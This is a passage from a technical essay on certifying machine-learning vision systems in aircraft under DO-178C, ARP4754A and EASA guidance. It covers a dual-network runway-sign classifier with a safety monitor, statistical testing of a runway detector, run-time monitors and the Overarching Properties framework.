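and a sign one metre high at 75 metres is only 176 / 75 ≈ 2.3 pixels high. It reaches 10 pixels at about 18 metres. The team chose its numbers arbitrarily, so the mismatch does not count against the method as such. But it is exactly what a check of software requirements against system requirements should catch, and the case study counted that check as "implicitly satisfied".

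The team qualified no tools. Under DO-178C, a developer must qualify a tool (show that it can be trusted) if it replaces a required activity and nobody checks its output. The labelling script is an obvious candidate for qualification. Its boxes were the reference answers for both training and testing, so the network could learn a consistent error in them and the tests could then count that error as correct. The team found imprecise boxes while investigating failed tests. In *Tool Qualification Aspects in ML-Based Airborne Systems Development* (2023), Dmitriev, Kaakai and colleagues propose extending the qualification criteria to tools that manage data and train models.

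Dmitriev and colleagues extend the level D argument to ARP4754A and to hardware, where the guidance also drops detailed traceability at that level. They describe ARP4754A's objectives as "black-box", meaning that they do not depend on the technology inside a component. This holds for its rules on managing requirements and configurations, but is less convincing for the safety assessment, where, as the taxiing example showed, analysts have no established way to list a vision algorithm's hazards or estimate their rates.

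The level D case is a sound reading of DO-178C. The standard would require little more of a conventional program at that level, and in both cases the result depends on tests against written requirements. But the tests support different conclusions. Someone testing the landing-gear warning can try 499 and 500 feet and reasonably assume that 300 feet behaves like 499, because the code compares height with one number. Images can't be grouped this way. Dmitriev and colleagues call this kind of testing impractical for learned systems when they discuss levels A to C, but the same difficulty affects their level D tests.

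The 95 per cent target also falls far short of the usual probability for a minor failure condition, about 10⁻³ per flight hour. On a flight that passed 20 signs, the classifier would miss one on average. An applicant could reply that a single missed sign has no safety effect while the pilots are looking outside, and the FAA requires no calculation for minor conditions. The approval would then depend on the pilots' attention, which may weaken when the system is right 19 times out of 20.

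### Two networks and a monitor

At level C, the low-level requirements apply again, along with tracing and statement coverage. *Towards Design Assurance Level C for Machine-Learning Airborne Applications* (2022), by the same three researchers, proposes handling them through architecture. ARP4754A allows the parts of a function to have lower levels than the function itself, so two level D parts can support a level C function if they are independent and a dangerous failure requires both to be wrong.

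In *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues built such a system for the version that warns and brakes. Both networks receive images from a forward-facing camera, but the networks differ by design in several ways.

| | Original network | Added network |
|---|---|---|
| Design | YOLOv2, which finds signs in one stage | Faster R-CNN, which proposes regions and then classifies them |
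| Core | DarkNet-19, 19 layers | ResNet50, 50 layers |
| Programming environment | MATLAB | Python |
| Source of training images | FlightGear | X-Plane, another flight simulator |

Different people developed the two networks, and the requirements also call for different hardware and testers. The added network scored 100 per cent on its test images.

A conventional program, the safety monitor, compares the two networks' outputs. If the networks give the same class of sign and their boxes overlap enough, the monitor passes on YOLOv2's answer. Otherwise it marks the output invalid. Overlap is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and the threshold is 0.32.

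The team chose this threshold to keep the system available more than 95 per cent of the time, which is a different aim from catching errors. Suppose Faster R-CNN places its box exactly on a sign and YOLOv2 places one of the same size half a width too far left. The overlap is 0.5 / 1.5 = 0.33, so the monitor accepts YOLOv2's box, although half of the sign lies outside it. The level D tests counted a detection as correct only if it overlapped the true box by more than 50 per cent. The monitor also compares only colour classes and boxes, so it would not detect misread text.

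The statistics behind the threshold contain a mistake. Dmitriev and colleagues fit the overlaps with a distribution that has a mean of 0.66 and a standard deviation of 0.54. Overlaps lie between 0 and 1, so with that mean their standard deviation cannot exceed 0.47.

Data management is stronger than in the level D study. The team wrote requirements for the images, covering three airports, four kinds of weather, four times of day, and three ranges each of distance, camera height and sideways offset. It tagged each image with the requirements it met, and its own tool, DataTrace, turned the tags into a traceability matrix and a chart of how many images covered each requirement. The team kept each of the two networks' images in a separate version-controlled store.

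This lets a reviewer see if, say, no image shows snow. But the categories allow 3 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,296 combinations, and the FlightGear collection has 500 images, so at least 61 per cent of the combinations have none. The distances are also very short, from 10 to 16 metres, even though the team kept the 75-metre system requirement. An aircraft taxiing at 10 metres per second covers 16 metres in 1.6 seconds, and in that time the system would have to find the sign, warn the crew, wait for a reaction and brake.

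Dmitriev and colleagues examined 23 objectives that level C adds. They count 14 as met directly, four as met by testing the model instead of the final code, and five as justified by the architecture, although their detailed table gives that justification for only four:

- identifying derived low-level requirements and giving them to the safety team
- tracing low-level requirements to high-level ones
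- showing that tests cover the low-level requirements
- statement coverage of the code

These objectives help reviewers find unintended behaviour. The team points out that EASA's 2023 guidance for machine learning contains no equivalent of any of them, so the team is not alone in thinking that they do not suit networks. EASA asks instead for other evidence about data and training. The sign classifier relies on the second network to catch what the missing evidence might have revealed, which works only if the two networks seldom make the same mistake.

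### When both networks miss the same sign

Suppose each network errs on 1 per cent of images. If the errors are independent, both err on 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01 per cent. Now suppose that 1 per cent of images show a badly blurred sign, that each network fails on half of these, and that each fails on 0.5 per cent of the rest. Each still errs on about 1 per cent overall, but both err on

0.01 × 0.5² + 0.99 × 0.005² ≈ 0.0025,

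or 0.25 per cent, which is 25 times as often. If the blurred signs always defeat both networks and nothing else defeats either, the joint rate is the full 1 per cent.

In general, if each network errs with probability p and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the joint rate is

p² + ρp(1 − p).

With p = 0.01, a correlation of only 0.05 gives 0.06 per cent, six times the independent figure.

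When both networks are wrong, the monitor catches the error only if their answers differ, and with so few possible answers they will often match. If one network misses a "do not enter" sign, the outputs disagree and the system can tell the crew that it has no valid reading, but if both miss it, both outputs are "no sign" and the monitor detects no error. Later images of the same sign may help if the errors are random, but dirt or snow on the sign will still be there as the aircraft approaches.

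Dmitriev and colleagues do not report how often both networks were wrong on the same image, and their tests were too small to provide a useful figure. The FlightGear test set has about 150 images. If each network had a 1 per cent error rate, they would be expected to fail together only once or twice, even if their errors always coincided. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the joint error rate was below 0.01 per cent, a tester would need about 30,000 images without a joint error. The team's script could generate that many in 17 hours, but the images would not show conditions the simulator leaves out, such as a scratched lens.

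Experiments on other systems give little reason to assume that failures are independent. In a 1986 study, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran a million tests on 27 versions of a conventional program, each written separately from the same specification. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *Beyond accuracy* (2020), by Robert Geirhos, Kristof Meding and Felix Wichmann, compared the mistakes of image-recognition networks and found them remarkably similar even when the networks had different designs. Neither study measured sign detectors, so neither provides a value of ρ for this system.

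Using different training images should reduce the correlation, and separate simulators are a sensible precaution. However, developers often start networks like these from weights already trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs. The article does not say whether this team did. If both networks started from ImageNet weights, they would share some training images.

The team is following established practice, since aviation has long accepted dissimilar computers without measuring how correlated their failures are. That practice was designed for components that are almost always right, with redundancy to guard against a rare leftover mistake. When a network errs on one image in a hundred, the system's safety depends largely on how often the redundant components are wrong at the same time.

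### EASA's limit on level reduction

The second issue of EASA's concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024, rules out this use of redundancy for now. It states that "no assurance level reduction should be performed for items within AI/ML constituents". A constituent is the part of a system that contains the machine learning and can include several pieces of hardware and software. If the two networks and their monitor form one constituent, each network must meet level C in full.

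An applicant might try to define each network as a separate constituent and place the monitor outside both. The wording seems to allow this, because the reduction would then take place between constituents and not within one. But EASA intends to revisit the limit once it has more experience with machine learning, which redrawing the boundary would not provide.

EASA does give credit for a monitor when an applicant can only partly meet the objectives for explaining a network or assuring its training. Monitoring the network's output and switching to a conventional backup may then cover the remaining risk. This cannot make up for gaps in the safety assessment, and it does not lower the network's level. The sign classifier has no conventional backup because its second channel is another network.

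The concept paper is not binding, and it does not undermine the level D case, which involves no reduction. It is a more basic obstacle for the self-taxiing version, because EASA will not initially accept learned constituents that contain level A or B items.

The architectural argument would not be enough there even without EASA's limit. Under ARP4754A, two independent parts can support a level B function if each is at level C, and a level A function if each is at level B, so each network would itself have to meet the objectives that the sign classifier avoided by treating its networks as level D. Dmitriev and colleagues list other possible remedies for the higher levels, including measures of neuron coverage, large numbers of simulated scenarios, and an in-flight check for neuron values outside the range seen on normal images. They describe all of these as still under evaluation. A self-taxiing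 aircraft also has no pilot to read the sign when the monitor rejects an answer, so it would have to stop or find its position by other means.

Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) note in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* that the aviation literature gives relatively little advice on how architecture affects the allocation of safety requirements, so a designer has little published guidance for choosing a better arrangement.

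Later work has moved towards the safety assessment that the sign studies left out. *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024) presents a process for calculating failure probabilities that accounts for a network's low integrity and variable performance. The programme for the Innovative Air Mobility Symposium (2025) lists Dmitriev as a certification engineer at MathWorks, which makes MATLAB, and as a member of the committee writing ARP6983, a planned standard for machine learning in aviation. Research on low-criticality uses has also continued. *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (2025) combines automated and manual checks into a measure of confidence and applies it to a network that distinguishes military from civilian vehicles in images from surveillance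 aircraft.

EASA published a proposed third issue of its concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned online essay, the draft would allow a reduction of one level for a function that demonstrably makes operations safer overall, though never for the most catastrophic failure conditions. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities that September, EASA (2026) wrote that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations". If the essay describes the draft correctly, the maker of a sign reader could seek the reduction by showing that the device prevents runway incursions, but adding a second network would not be enough to qualify.

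## Vision-based landing: what testing and run-time checks can prove

The sign classifier avoided the traceability problem by treating its networks as level D. Xwing, a San Francisco company that was developing an autonomous cargo aircraft, proposed doing without traceability at level C by leaving the weights unexplained and using tests to show that the network rarely fails. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023) set out the argument in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* and apply it to a network that finds the runway during landing. They wrote that the work was already supplementing the aircraft's certification with the FAA.

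### A failure rate in place of an explanation

Another Xwing paper, *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2023), explains why the company thought a camera needed different evidence from a conventional sensor such as radar. A radar sends out its own signal, and engineers can model each step from pulse to detection, so they can analyse it from the bottom up. A camera image is affected by too many unknowns to model them all. Gariel and colleagues therefore judge vision from the top down, by training a network and measuring its performance statistically. Their goal is for acceptable performance on a certification dataset to imply acceptable performance in operation.

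Durand and colleagues decline to open the "black box" at all. They argue that network designs change too quickly to certify one by one, and that allowing only interpretable models would sacrifice performance. Their procedure has five steps:

1. The applicant defines the operational design domain, the conditions in which the function is meant to work, and the proportion of time it will spend in each.
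2. The usual ARP4754A safety assessment gives the network an assurance level and a permitted probability of failure.
3. A separate certification team keeps a set of test images that the developers never see.
4. The developers freeze the network and convert it for the flight computer, using DO-178C for the software that runs it.
5. The applicant estimates the probability of failure over the whole domain and compares it with the permitted figure.

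They consider it enough for certification to trace the certification images and whatever is needed to rebuild the network, such as its structure and weights. They encourage developers to keep records of the training images too, but think these may be less critical because the same data could produce many different networks. Daedalean's traces back to the training images would then be optional, and the search for unintended behaviour would depend entirely on the tests.

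According to its summary, the article provides theoretical guarantees, but it contains no theorem. Its main result is an estimated probability. The accuracy of that estimate depends on the assumed proportions of flying conditions, the realism of the simulated images and how well a statistical model fills the gaps between tests.

### The landing experiment

In Xwing's example, failing to detect the runway is a major failure condition, and the network may fail in at most 10⁻⁴ of approaches. The FAA's usual figure for a major condition is 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. The example counts only missed runways. Reporting a runway in the wrong place could be more dangerous, but the article leaves that error to other checks.

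The developers trained the network on 23,442 real images from 45 flights and 5,000 synthetic ones, and tuned it on 4,067 images from ten more flights. The certification set had 3,488 images from nine flights. No landing contributed images to both development and certification. The developers deliberately trained on all 65 airports that Xwing's cargo airline served, and call this "healthy" overfitting. This is sensible if the aircraft stays on those routes, but the results would then be little evidence of how the network performs at a new airport. The article reports an average precision of 0.89 for the runway's outline on the tuning images, but gives no accuracy figures for the certification set.

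*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) introduces the method used to estimate the failure probability. Each test sets a glide slope angle and a distance to the runway. The flight simulator X-Plane draws the corresponding image, and the network either finds the runway or misses it. From the results so far, a statistical model called a Gaussian process predicts the chance of failure at every untested combination of angle and distance, and how uncertain that prediction is. Each round then adds three tests: one where the prediction is least certain, one on the predicted boundary between success and failure, and one inside a predicted failure region.

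At the end, the program lays a grid of 500 by 500 points over the domain and calculates

P = Σ p(x) g(x) / Σ p(x),

where p(x) is how likely the aircraft is to be at point x, and g(x) is 1 if the model predicts a failure there and 0 otherwise.

This method finds failures efficiently. Moss and colleagues found 571 failures in 999 tests, and would have expected about six from sampling ordinary approaches. On three artificial problems with known answers, their estimates were accurate to within 1 per cent. They estimated the runway detector's failure probability at 5.8 × 10⁻³, which is 58 times Xwing's target. Durand and colleagues suggest that an applicant whose detector misses its target could retrain the network or switch it on only within 2 nautical miles of the runway.

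Durand and colleagues also report 5.8 × 10⁻³, but after 33 rounds instead of 333 and with different assumptions about where the aircraft flies. Moss and colleagues assume that distances follow half a bell curve with a spread of 1 nautical mile, cut off at 4, while Durand and colleagues use a spread of 1.5. A detector that missed every runway more than 3 nautical miles away and found all the others would have a failure probability of 0.26 per cent under the first assumption and 3.8 per cent under the second, about fourteen times as much. Getting the same result from both would be a surprising coincidence, so at least one article probably describes its run incorrectly. Moss and colleagues stress that the figure depends heavily on the assumed distribution.

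The units don't match the requirement either, because the method estimates the share of images on which the detector fails, while the requirement applies to approaches. The imaginary detector would fail at the start of every approach that began 4 nautical miles out, however small its share of failed images. But missing one image in a long sequence may have no effect, because tracking software can fill the gap.

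### How much testing a low rate requires

Counting failures in real flights avoids the Gaussian process, but takes a long time. The calculation is the one that gave 3 × 10⁹ hours for a rate of 10⁻⁹. If failures are independent, 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below r per hour requires a failure-free test of

T = ln(20) / r ≈ 3 / r.

The same rule works for approaches if r is the probability of failure per approach. Xwing's airline had 35 aircraft and more than 400 flights a week, and the last column assumes 400 approaches a week.

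| Target rate | Hours or approaches with no failure | If one failure occurs | Time at 400 approaches a week, no failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 47,000 | 1.4 years |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 470,000 | 14 years |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 47 million | 1,400 years |

A small airline could therefore test Xwing's target directly by carrying the camera on routine flights without letting it control anything. It could not do this for a hazardous failure condition, where the target is 10⁻⁷. The count applies only to one frozen network. If the developers retrain it after a failure, they have to restart the count unless they can show that the new network is at least as good on everything the old one got right.

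Video seems to offer a shortcut, because an hour at 30 images a second gives 108,000 images. But successive images show nearly the same runway in nearly the same light, so a network that fails on one will probably fail on the next. For m images per flight and a correlation ρ between their errors, n images are worth roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Xwing's certification set has about 388 images per flight. If ρ is 0.1, its 3,488 images are worth about 88, and if ρ is 0.5 they are worth about 18. Even a perfect score would then show only that the error rate was below about 3 per cent in the first case and 15 per cent in the second. A tester who treated the images as independent would claim 0.09 per cent.

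More flights solve this problem only if they represent the conditions the aircraft will meet in service. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), a study by GE researchers for the FAA, gives an example using small networks that estimate an aircraft's sideways position and heading from simulated images of a single runway. A network trained only on afternoon images had an average squared error of 3.3 on other afternoon images and 68.9 at night. More afternoon tests would not have revealed the larger error. A test that includes some night flights can also hide a high error rate at night if those flights are a small share of the sample, because the result is an average over all the conditions sampled.

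### What simulation can add

A simulator can place the aircraft in positions too dangerous for a test flight, put the sun directly behind the runway, and label every image exactly. Developers can therefore use one to find where a network fails, and Moss and colleagues' method does this well, but using a simulator to show that failures are rare is much harder.

Let δ be the share of real operating conditions in which the network succeeds on the simulated image but fails on the real one. Then

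real failure probability ≤ simulated failure probability + δ.

Even a simulated failure probability of zero is therefore only as good as the evidence about δ. Both Xwing articles on the runway detector propose checking a selection of simulated points in flight. If 100 points chosen at random from normal operations all agreed with the simulator, a tester could say with 95 per cent confidence that δ was below 3 per cent. Showing that δ was below 10⁻⁴ would take about 30,000 flown points, as many as a direct test would need. Choosing points near the predicted failure boundary would uncover simulator errors sooner, but would not bound δ without further assumptions.

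The Gaussian process also assumes that neighbouring points behave similarly, so it can miss a small pocket of failures between two tested points, and at a target of 10⁻⁴ a small pocket matters. The example has only two dimensions. If variables such as time of day brought the total to six, a grid with 500 steps in each dimension would need about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ points. Moss and colleagues say that their grid may not scale well and suggest other sampling methods for larger problems.

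### Bounds from learning theory

Learning theory can bound a network's error on new images using its error on the training images. Suppose that training chooses one network from a finite set of |H| possible networks, using n independent images. With probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is now the accepted chance that the bound is wrong,

true error rate ≤ training error rate + √( (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ).

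The term ln|H| is included because a larger set of candidate networks is more likely to contain one that fits the training images by chance.

Each network in Daedalean's flight-tested landing system has about 2.25 million weights. With 32 bits per weight, there are about 2^72,000,000 possible networks, so ln|H| is about 50 million. With Daedalean's 200,000 real images, the square root is about 11. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the formula gives no useful limit. Reducing the square root to 10⁻⁴ would take about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ independent images.

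More refined bounds depend on how tightly the training data constrains the weights, rather than on the number of possible networks. In 2017, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy applied one to networks that sorted handwritten digits into two groups, and obtained upper limits on the error of about 16 to 22 per cent, when the measured error was about 3 per cent. This was an important theoretical result because most earlier bounds for such networks exceeded 100 per cent, but these limits are still far too high to show that a network meets a target of 10⁻⁴.

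Testing on separate images avoids most of the difficulty because the network is fixed before the test, so |H| is 1 and the size of the network no longer matters. With 3,488 independent images and δ = 0.05, the square root is about 0.02, and the 3/r rule gives a tighter bound if there are no errors. This is a good argument for Xwing's locked certification set. But if the developers see the results and retrain repeatedly, they are again choosing a network partly by its test score.

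A related method, conformal prediction, gives a guarantee about the position of the runway. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) applies it to two versions of the YOLO detector. In the basic method, testers measure how much each predicted box must grow to contain the whole runway in a separate calibration set of labelled images, then choose a margin large enough for nearly all of these images. If new images come from the same source, a box enlarged by this margin will contain the runway with at least the chosen probability. To limit the risk of missing part of the runway to 10⁻⁴, the method needs at least 9,999 independent calibration images, and for 10⁻⁷ it needs nearly ten million. The guarantee is again an average, so frequent failures at dusk could be offset by very few at noon.

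### Predicted uncertainty and a consistency check

Tests cannot establish the lowest rates, so designers also try to catch wrong answers in flight. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) describes such a check, built at Stanford University with support from Airbus's A³ unit.

Their network finds the four corners of the runway in an image of 224 by 224 pixels. It divides the image into a coarse grid and scores every cell for each corner. For each corner, it turns the scores into weights that add up to 1 and uses them to average the cells' positions. If one cell has a weight of 0.75 and its neighbour 0.25, the network places the corner a quarter of the way from the first to the second. It can therefore locate a corner much more finely than the grid spacing. It also predicts a standard deviation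 σ for each corner's horizontal and vertical coordinates, so it outputs 16 numbers in all.

Nobody labels the images with the correct σ. The network learns it from a training penalty, which for an error of e pixels in one coordinate is normally

½ (e / σ)² + ln σ.

If the error is typically 2 pixels, a σ of 1 gives a penalty of 2.0, a σ of 2 gives 1.2, and a σ of 4 gives 1.5. The network does best when σ matches the typical size of its error. The article prints the second term with twice this weight, which would favour a σ about 30 per cent too small. If the team trained with the printed formula, that may help explain the slight overconfidence it found.

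Predictions are calibrated if their errors fall within the stated ranges as often as stated. For example, about 68 per cent of errors should be smaller than σ. A network could achieve this by always giving the same large σ, so Valentin and colleagues also checked that σ was small when it should be. It was typically about one pixel. For safety-critical use, they recommend increasing every σ by about 20 per cent to make the network fully calibrated on its validation images.

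The team used 10,093 training images and 1,261 validation images from LARD, a public collection of runway approaches. The table compares the mean error with that of a conventional output layer on the same three networks.

| Network | Conventional output | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 1.46 pixels | 0.80 pixels |
| ResNet50 | 2.50 pixels | 0.65 pixels |
| EfficientNet B5 | 10.59 pixels | 0.50 pixels |

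All the networks processed 30 to 60 images a second on a laptop. However, the team cropped each image around the known position of the runway, so the test didn't include finding it. The team also chose the validation images at random, which doesn't test performance on unfamiliar runways. Daedalean's network was overconfident on those. Valentin and colleagues expect calibration only on data to which the network generalises well, so they add a second check.

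The check adapts a method satellite receivers use to compare redundant measurements. The software first finds the aircraft position and orientation that best fit the four corners. It then calculates where the corners should appear from there, subtracts the network's outputs, divides each difference by its σ, and adds up the squares. A large total s means that no possible aircraft position fits the network's outputs.

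Four corners give eight coordinates, and position and orientation use up six. If the errors follow the stated bell curves, the chance that s exceeds a threshold t is then

e^(−t/2).

A threshold t of 13.8 gives one false alarm in 1,000 images. If every σ is too small by the factor of 1.2 that the team found, s is 1.44 times too large, and the same threshold gives a false alarm in about one image in 120. If σ is too large, real errors are more likely to pass undetected.

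On the validation images, s closely followed the expected distribution. The team then moved the far end of the runway by 184 metres to imitate a mistake the network had made, and the new values of s were clearly separate from the normal ones. The result is encouraging for this kind of error, but the team tested no other kind, and the article doesn't report what share of errors the check missed.

Some errors will always pass the check, because it has eight measurements for six unknowns, which leaves only two to spare. If the network places all four corners 10 pixels too far right, the software calculates that the aircraft is pointing slightly further left, and the corners still fit. The corners of a parallel runway with the same dimensions would also fit perfectly. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the method becomes weaker as the corner errors become more correlated, and that it detects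 nothing when they are perfectly correlated.

### Whether a monitor can carry the safety case

In run-time assurance, a monitor watches a complex function and switches to a simpler backup when something looks wrong. NASA contractors presented the idea as an alternative to current practice in *Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes* (Peterson, DeVore and colleagues, 2020). The standards body ASTM has a practice for using it on uncrewed aircraft, F3269-21, which is meant to help with functions that are hard to certify by traditional methods. The approach is attractive for vision because a developer might build the monitor and backup conventionally, to a high assurance level, and leave the network at a lower one.

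A monitor turns some wrong answers into missing ones. Suppose the network is wrong on a share e of approaches, the monitor misses a share m of those errors, and it wrongly rejects good answers on a share f of approaches. Then

undetected wrong answers = e × m

missing answers = e × (1 − m) + f.

If the network makes an error on one approach in 1,000 (e = 10⁻³) and the target for undetected errors is 10⁻⁷ per approach, the run-time check must miss no more than one error in 10,000 (m ≤ 10⁻⁴). To show this by testing, engineers would need the check to catch about 30,000 independent network errors without missing any. Collecting that many errors would take 30 million approaches, as many as testing the 10⁻⁷ target directly. Developers can shorten the work by creating errors artificially, as Valentin and colleagues did, but the result applies only to the kinds of error they thought to create. A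 geometric argument is stronger where one exists, because it can rule out a whole class of errors without counting them.

The errors a monitor can catch also depend on its type. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026), a runway-detection study by researchers at Thales and French laboratories, distinguishes three types.

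| Monitor | Condition for accepting an image | An error that could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain | It comes from the intended operating conditions | A misleading reflection in permitted weather |
| Out-of-distribution | It resembles the training data | A mistake on a familiar kind of image |
| Out-of-model-scope | The network's internal values or output look normal | A wrong answer that looks like a normal one |

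Out-of-distribution detection is popular because networks tend to do worse on unfamiliar data. Dario and colleagues, following earlier work, call it at best a rough proxy for error, since a network can succeed on unfamiliar images and fail on familiar ones. For example, one GE network trained on all four lighting conditions still had an average squared error of 15.7 at night, compared with 2.7 to 3.7 in the other three. Because the network had trained on night images, a filter that rejected only unfamiliar images would probably let them through.

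A monitor that uses the same image as the network may fail for the same reason. For example, glare that shifts all the corners together defeats both the network and the geometric check. Durand and colleagues list other checks on their runway detector, including comparing its output with satellite positioning and a radio landing beam. Their errors have different causes, so they are better monitors. But they are unavailable when the camera is most needed, to replace a lost satellite signal or to land at an airport with no beam.

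Rejecting too often is also a problem. At 30 images a second, a one-minute approach has 1,800 checks, so a false alarm rate of one in 1,000 would cause about two rejections per approach. Tracking software could bridge isolated gaps, but haze would cause long runs of rejections, and the aircraft would lose its guidance.

How serious this is depends on what the aircraft can do next. During an approach, the pilot or autopilot can usually climb away and try again, so the safety case can tolerate many more missing answers than wrong ones. Paul and colleagues study a harder case, a hypothetical level A system that keeps an aircraft on the runway centreline after touchdown. They classify both loss of steering and incorrect steering as catastrophic. An input filter in front of each network rejects unfamiliar images, and the network then gives no output, so the filter prevents incorrect steering only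 by causing loss of steering. From the two formulas above, wrong and missing answers together can never be rarer than e, so a monitor cannot make this system safer unless something else can steer.

The design has three cameras, each with its own filter and network, so that one can fail safely. But darkness or low sun can affect all three at once, and they would then all give no output or agree on a wrong one. The flight management system must announce a failure if all three disagree for ten consecutive cycles, so two networks making the same mistake would not trigger the announcement. Paul and colleagues accept that a network may give a wrong output for an ordinary image it has never seen, and that a downstream component may have to catch the error.

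Researchers are trying to combine tests before flight with monitoring during flight. At NASA's Ames Research Center, He and Schumann have combined a statistical analysis of a centreline-tracking network with a run-time monitor. An FAA-sponsored project that ran from 2021 to 2024 assessed run-time assurance alongside other methods. Its final report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026), calls for new AI-specific standards and more research on real-time monitoring. It concludes that safety assurance and certification still need significant advances before AI systems can be used in safety-critical roles.

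## Overarching Properties: a proposed alternative to fixed objectives

The FAA has also sponsored work on a more general route to approval. An applicant would show that a product has three broad qualities, called the Overarching Properties, and would choose the evidence for them, instead of meeting DO-178C's list of objectives. Boniol and colleagues consider this the right framework for computer vision and name EASA, the FAA, NASA, ONERA and a panel of companies as its developers.

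Work on the Overarching Properties began at an FAA workshop in December 2015, and the working group presented a first version in Texas the following September. Reactions ranged from "madder than a wet hen" to "ready and rarin' to go", according to *Understanding the Overarching Properties* (Holloway, 2019), the NASA document that defines the properties. *Overarching Properties*, a web page by the consultancy Patmos Engineering, says the concerns were mostly about training, consistency, oversight, cost savings and acceptance by other authorities. The working group finished the current version in April 2019.

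### The three properties

The table paraphrases each property and applies it to the landing-gear warning.

| Property | What it demands | Landing-gear warning |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The written record of the intended behaviour correctly and completely captures what the stakeholders want | The requirement names the right height and flap setting, and omits no situation in which pilots need the warning |
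| Correctness | The implementation matches that record in foreseeable operating conditions | The warning comes on at 499 feet, and behaves as written when the altimeter fails |
| Innocuity | Any part of the implementation that the record does not require has no unacceptable effect | A leftover routine that counts warnings cannot delay or silence one |

Stakeholders include everyone with an interest in the product and the authority to influence its design. What they want must include everything the safety assessment and regulations require. Foreseeable conditions cover "all known normal and abnormal conditions", and an effect is unacceptable if it compromises the safety assessment.

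Innocuity is more permissive than traceability because a leftover routine that does not trace to a requirement may stay if the developer shows that it is harmless. This helps companies that reuse a component with more features than the new product needs.

The text also sets conditions for showing that a product has the properties. It requires a safety assessment, a record of the operating conditions and an assurance level. The applicant must define and follow a process, and show that the product works as part of the whole system. If engineers break the requirements into tiers, they must define how they will show that each tier agrees with the one above. Holloway presents the properties as an additional choice, and an applicant could propose DO-178C as the process for achieving them.

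### What changes for machine vision

Boniol and colleagues say that the framework no longer requires determinism, traceability or coverage. Its three properties do not require them, but an applicant may still want to use them as evidence. Repeatable runs help engineers reproduce a fault in the odometer, and structural coverage helps them find leftover code. Structural coverage reveals little about a network, so an applicant could drop it there and put the effort into better test images.

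The Overarching Properties still require a product to do what its requirements state, under the name Correctness. The odometer misled by the crossing airliner lacks Correctness, even if its code follows its design exactly, because passing aircraft are a known condition at any airport. Holloway also says a product fails whenever it does not do what it was meant to do, even if the mistake was in recording the intent. On that reading, algorithm-associated hazards are failures, although analysts still have to find them and estimate their rates.

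Boniol and colleagues derive five activities for vision systems. The table shows how they apply to the eVO odometer and to the network that interprets the scene.

| Activity | Odometer | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the intended behaviour and conditions of use | Estimate movement, and state a large uncertainty whenever the estimate is wrong | Collect labelled images that sample the conditions closely enough to miss no significant situation |
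| Identify hazards and build test sets that contain them | Examine each stage of the calculation; for example, landmarks on one flat surface may fit more than one camera position | Simulate rare scenes, and search for small image changes that alter the output |
| Detect errors in operation | Check image quality, the number of landmarks and agreement with motion sensors | Reject uncertain or unfamiliar images |
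| Show that the algorithm meets its requirements | Check that the stated uncertainty covers the real error and that the solver finishes in time | Measure errors on test images, and try to prove that small image changes cannot alter the output |
| Explain the result to users and authorities | Engineers can already inspect each step | Show what in the image led to the output |

Some of these are much further from practical use than others. The proofs about small image changes take exponentially more computation as the number of features grows, so they are hard to apply to large images. Each proof also covers only images close to the one the engineers started from.

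The fifth activity comes from neither the existing standards nor the Overarching Properties. Boniol and colleagues add it because a user who misunderstands a system may act wrongly, and because investigators could use logged explanations after a failure. They acknowledge that nobody has settled how to judge whether an explanation faithfully reflects what a network did. Until someone does, a plausible but false explanation could make a pilot trust a wrong answer.

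### Intent when images are the specification

Holloway's text assumes that stakeholders know enough to express the behaviour they want. An applicant must state this assumption but need not justify it. That is reasonable for a landing-gear warning, but it ignores the main difficulty with a runway detector, which is that developers have to specify it by example.

Daw and Holloway's *From Skepticism to Understanding* replies to several criticisms of the properties and suggests how to divide the problem of unseen inputs among them. Developers would state the required performance on unseen inputs as part of Intent and test it under Correctness. Under Innocuity, they would argue that the system stays safe on inputs beyond those they tested. This is workable because a tester can check a requirement such as "find the runway on 9,999 of 10,000 approaches in these conditions" without any rule about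 pixels. However, the evidence is then statistical and has all the limits of testing for rare failures. Boniol and colleagues also ask how such performance figures relate to the hazards of the whole system, and how to set acceptable trade-offs, for example between missed runways and false detections.

The runway-alignment study by Paul and colleagues at GE shows how easily a written record can fall short. Their sample requirement is for the system to compute the angle between the aircraft and the runway centreline during approach and landing. It specifies no accuracy, and it omits the sideways distance from the centreline, which the network also calculates and the steering depends on. The training images show an aircraft moving along a runway, so they do not cover the approach. The requirements only illustrate a method, but a reviewer checking them for Intent should notice all three gaps,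 so the check is useful even when nobody can complete it.

### Innocuity in a network without separate parts

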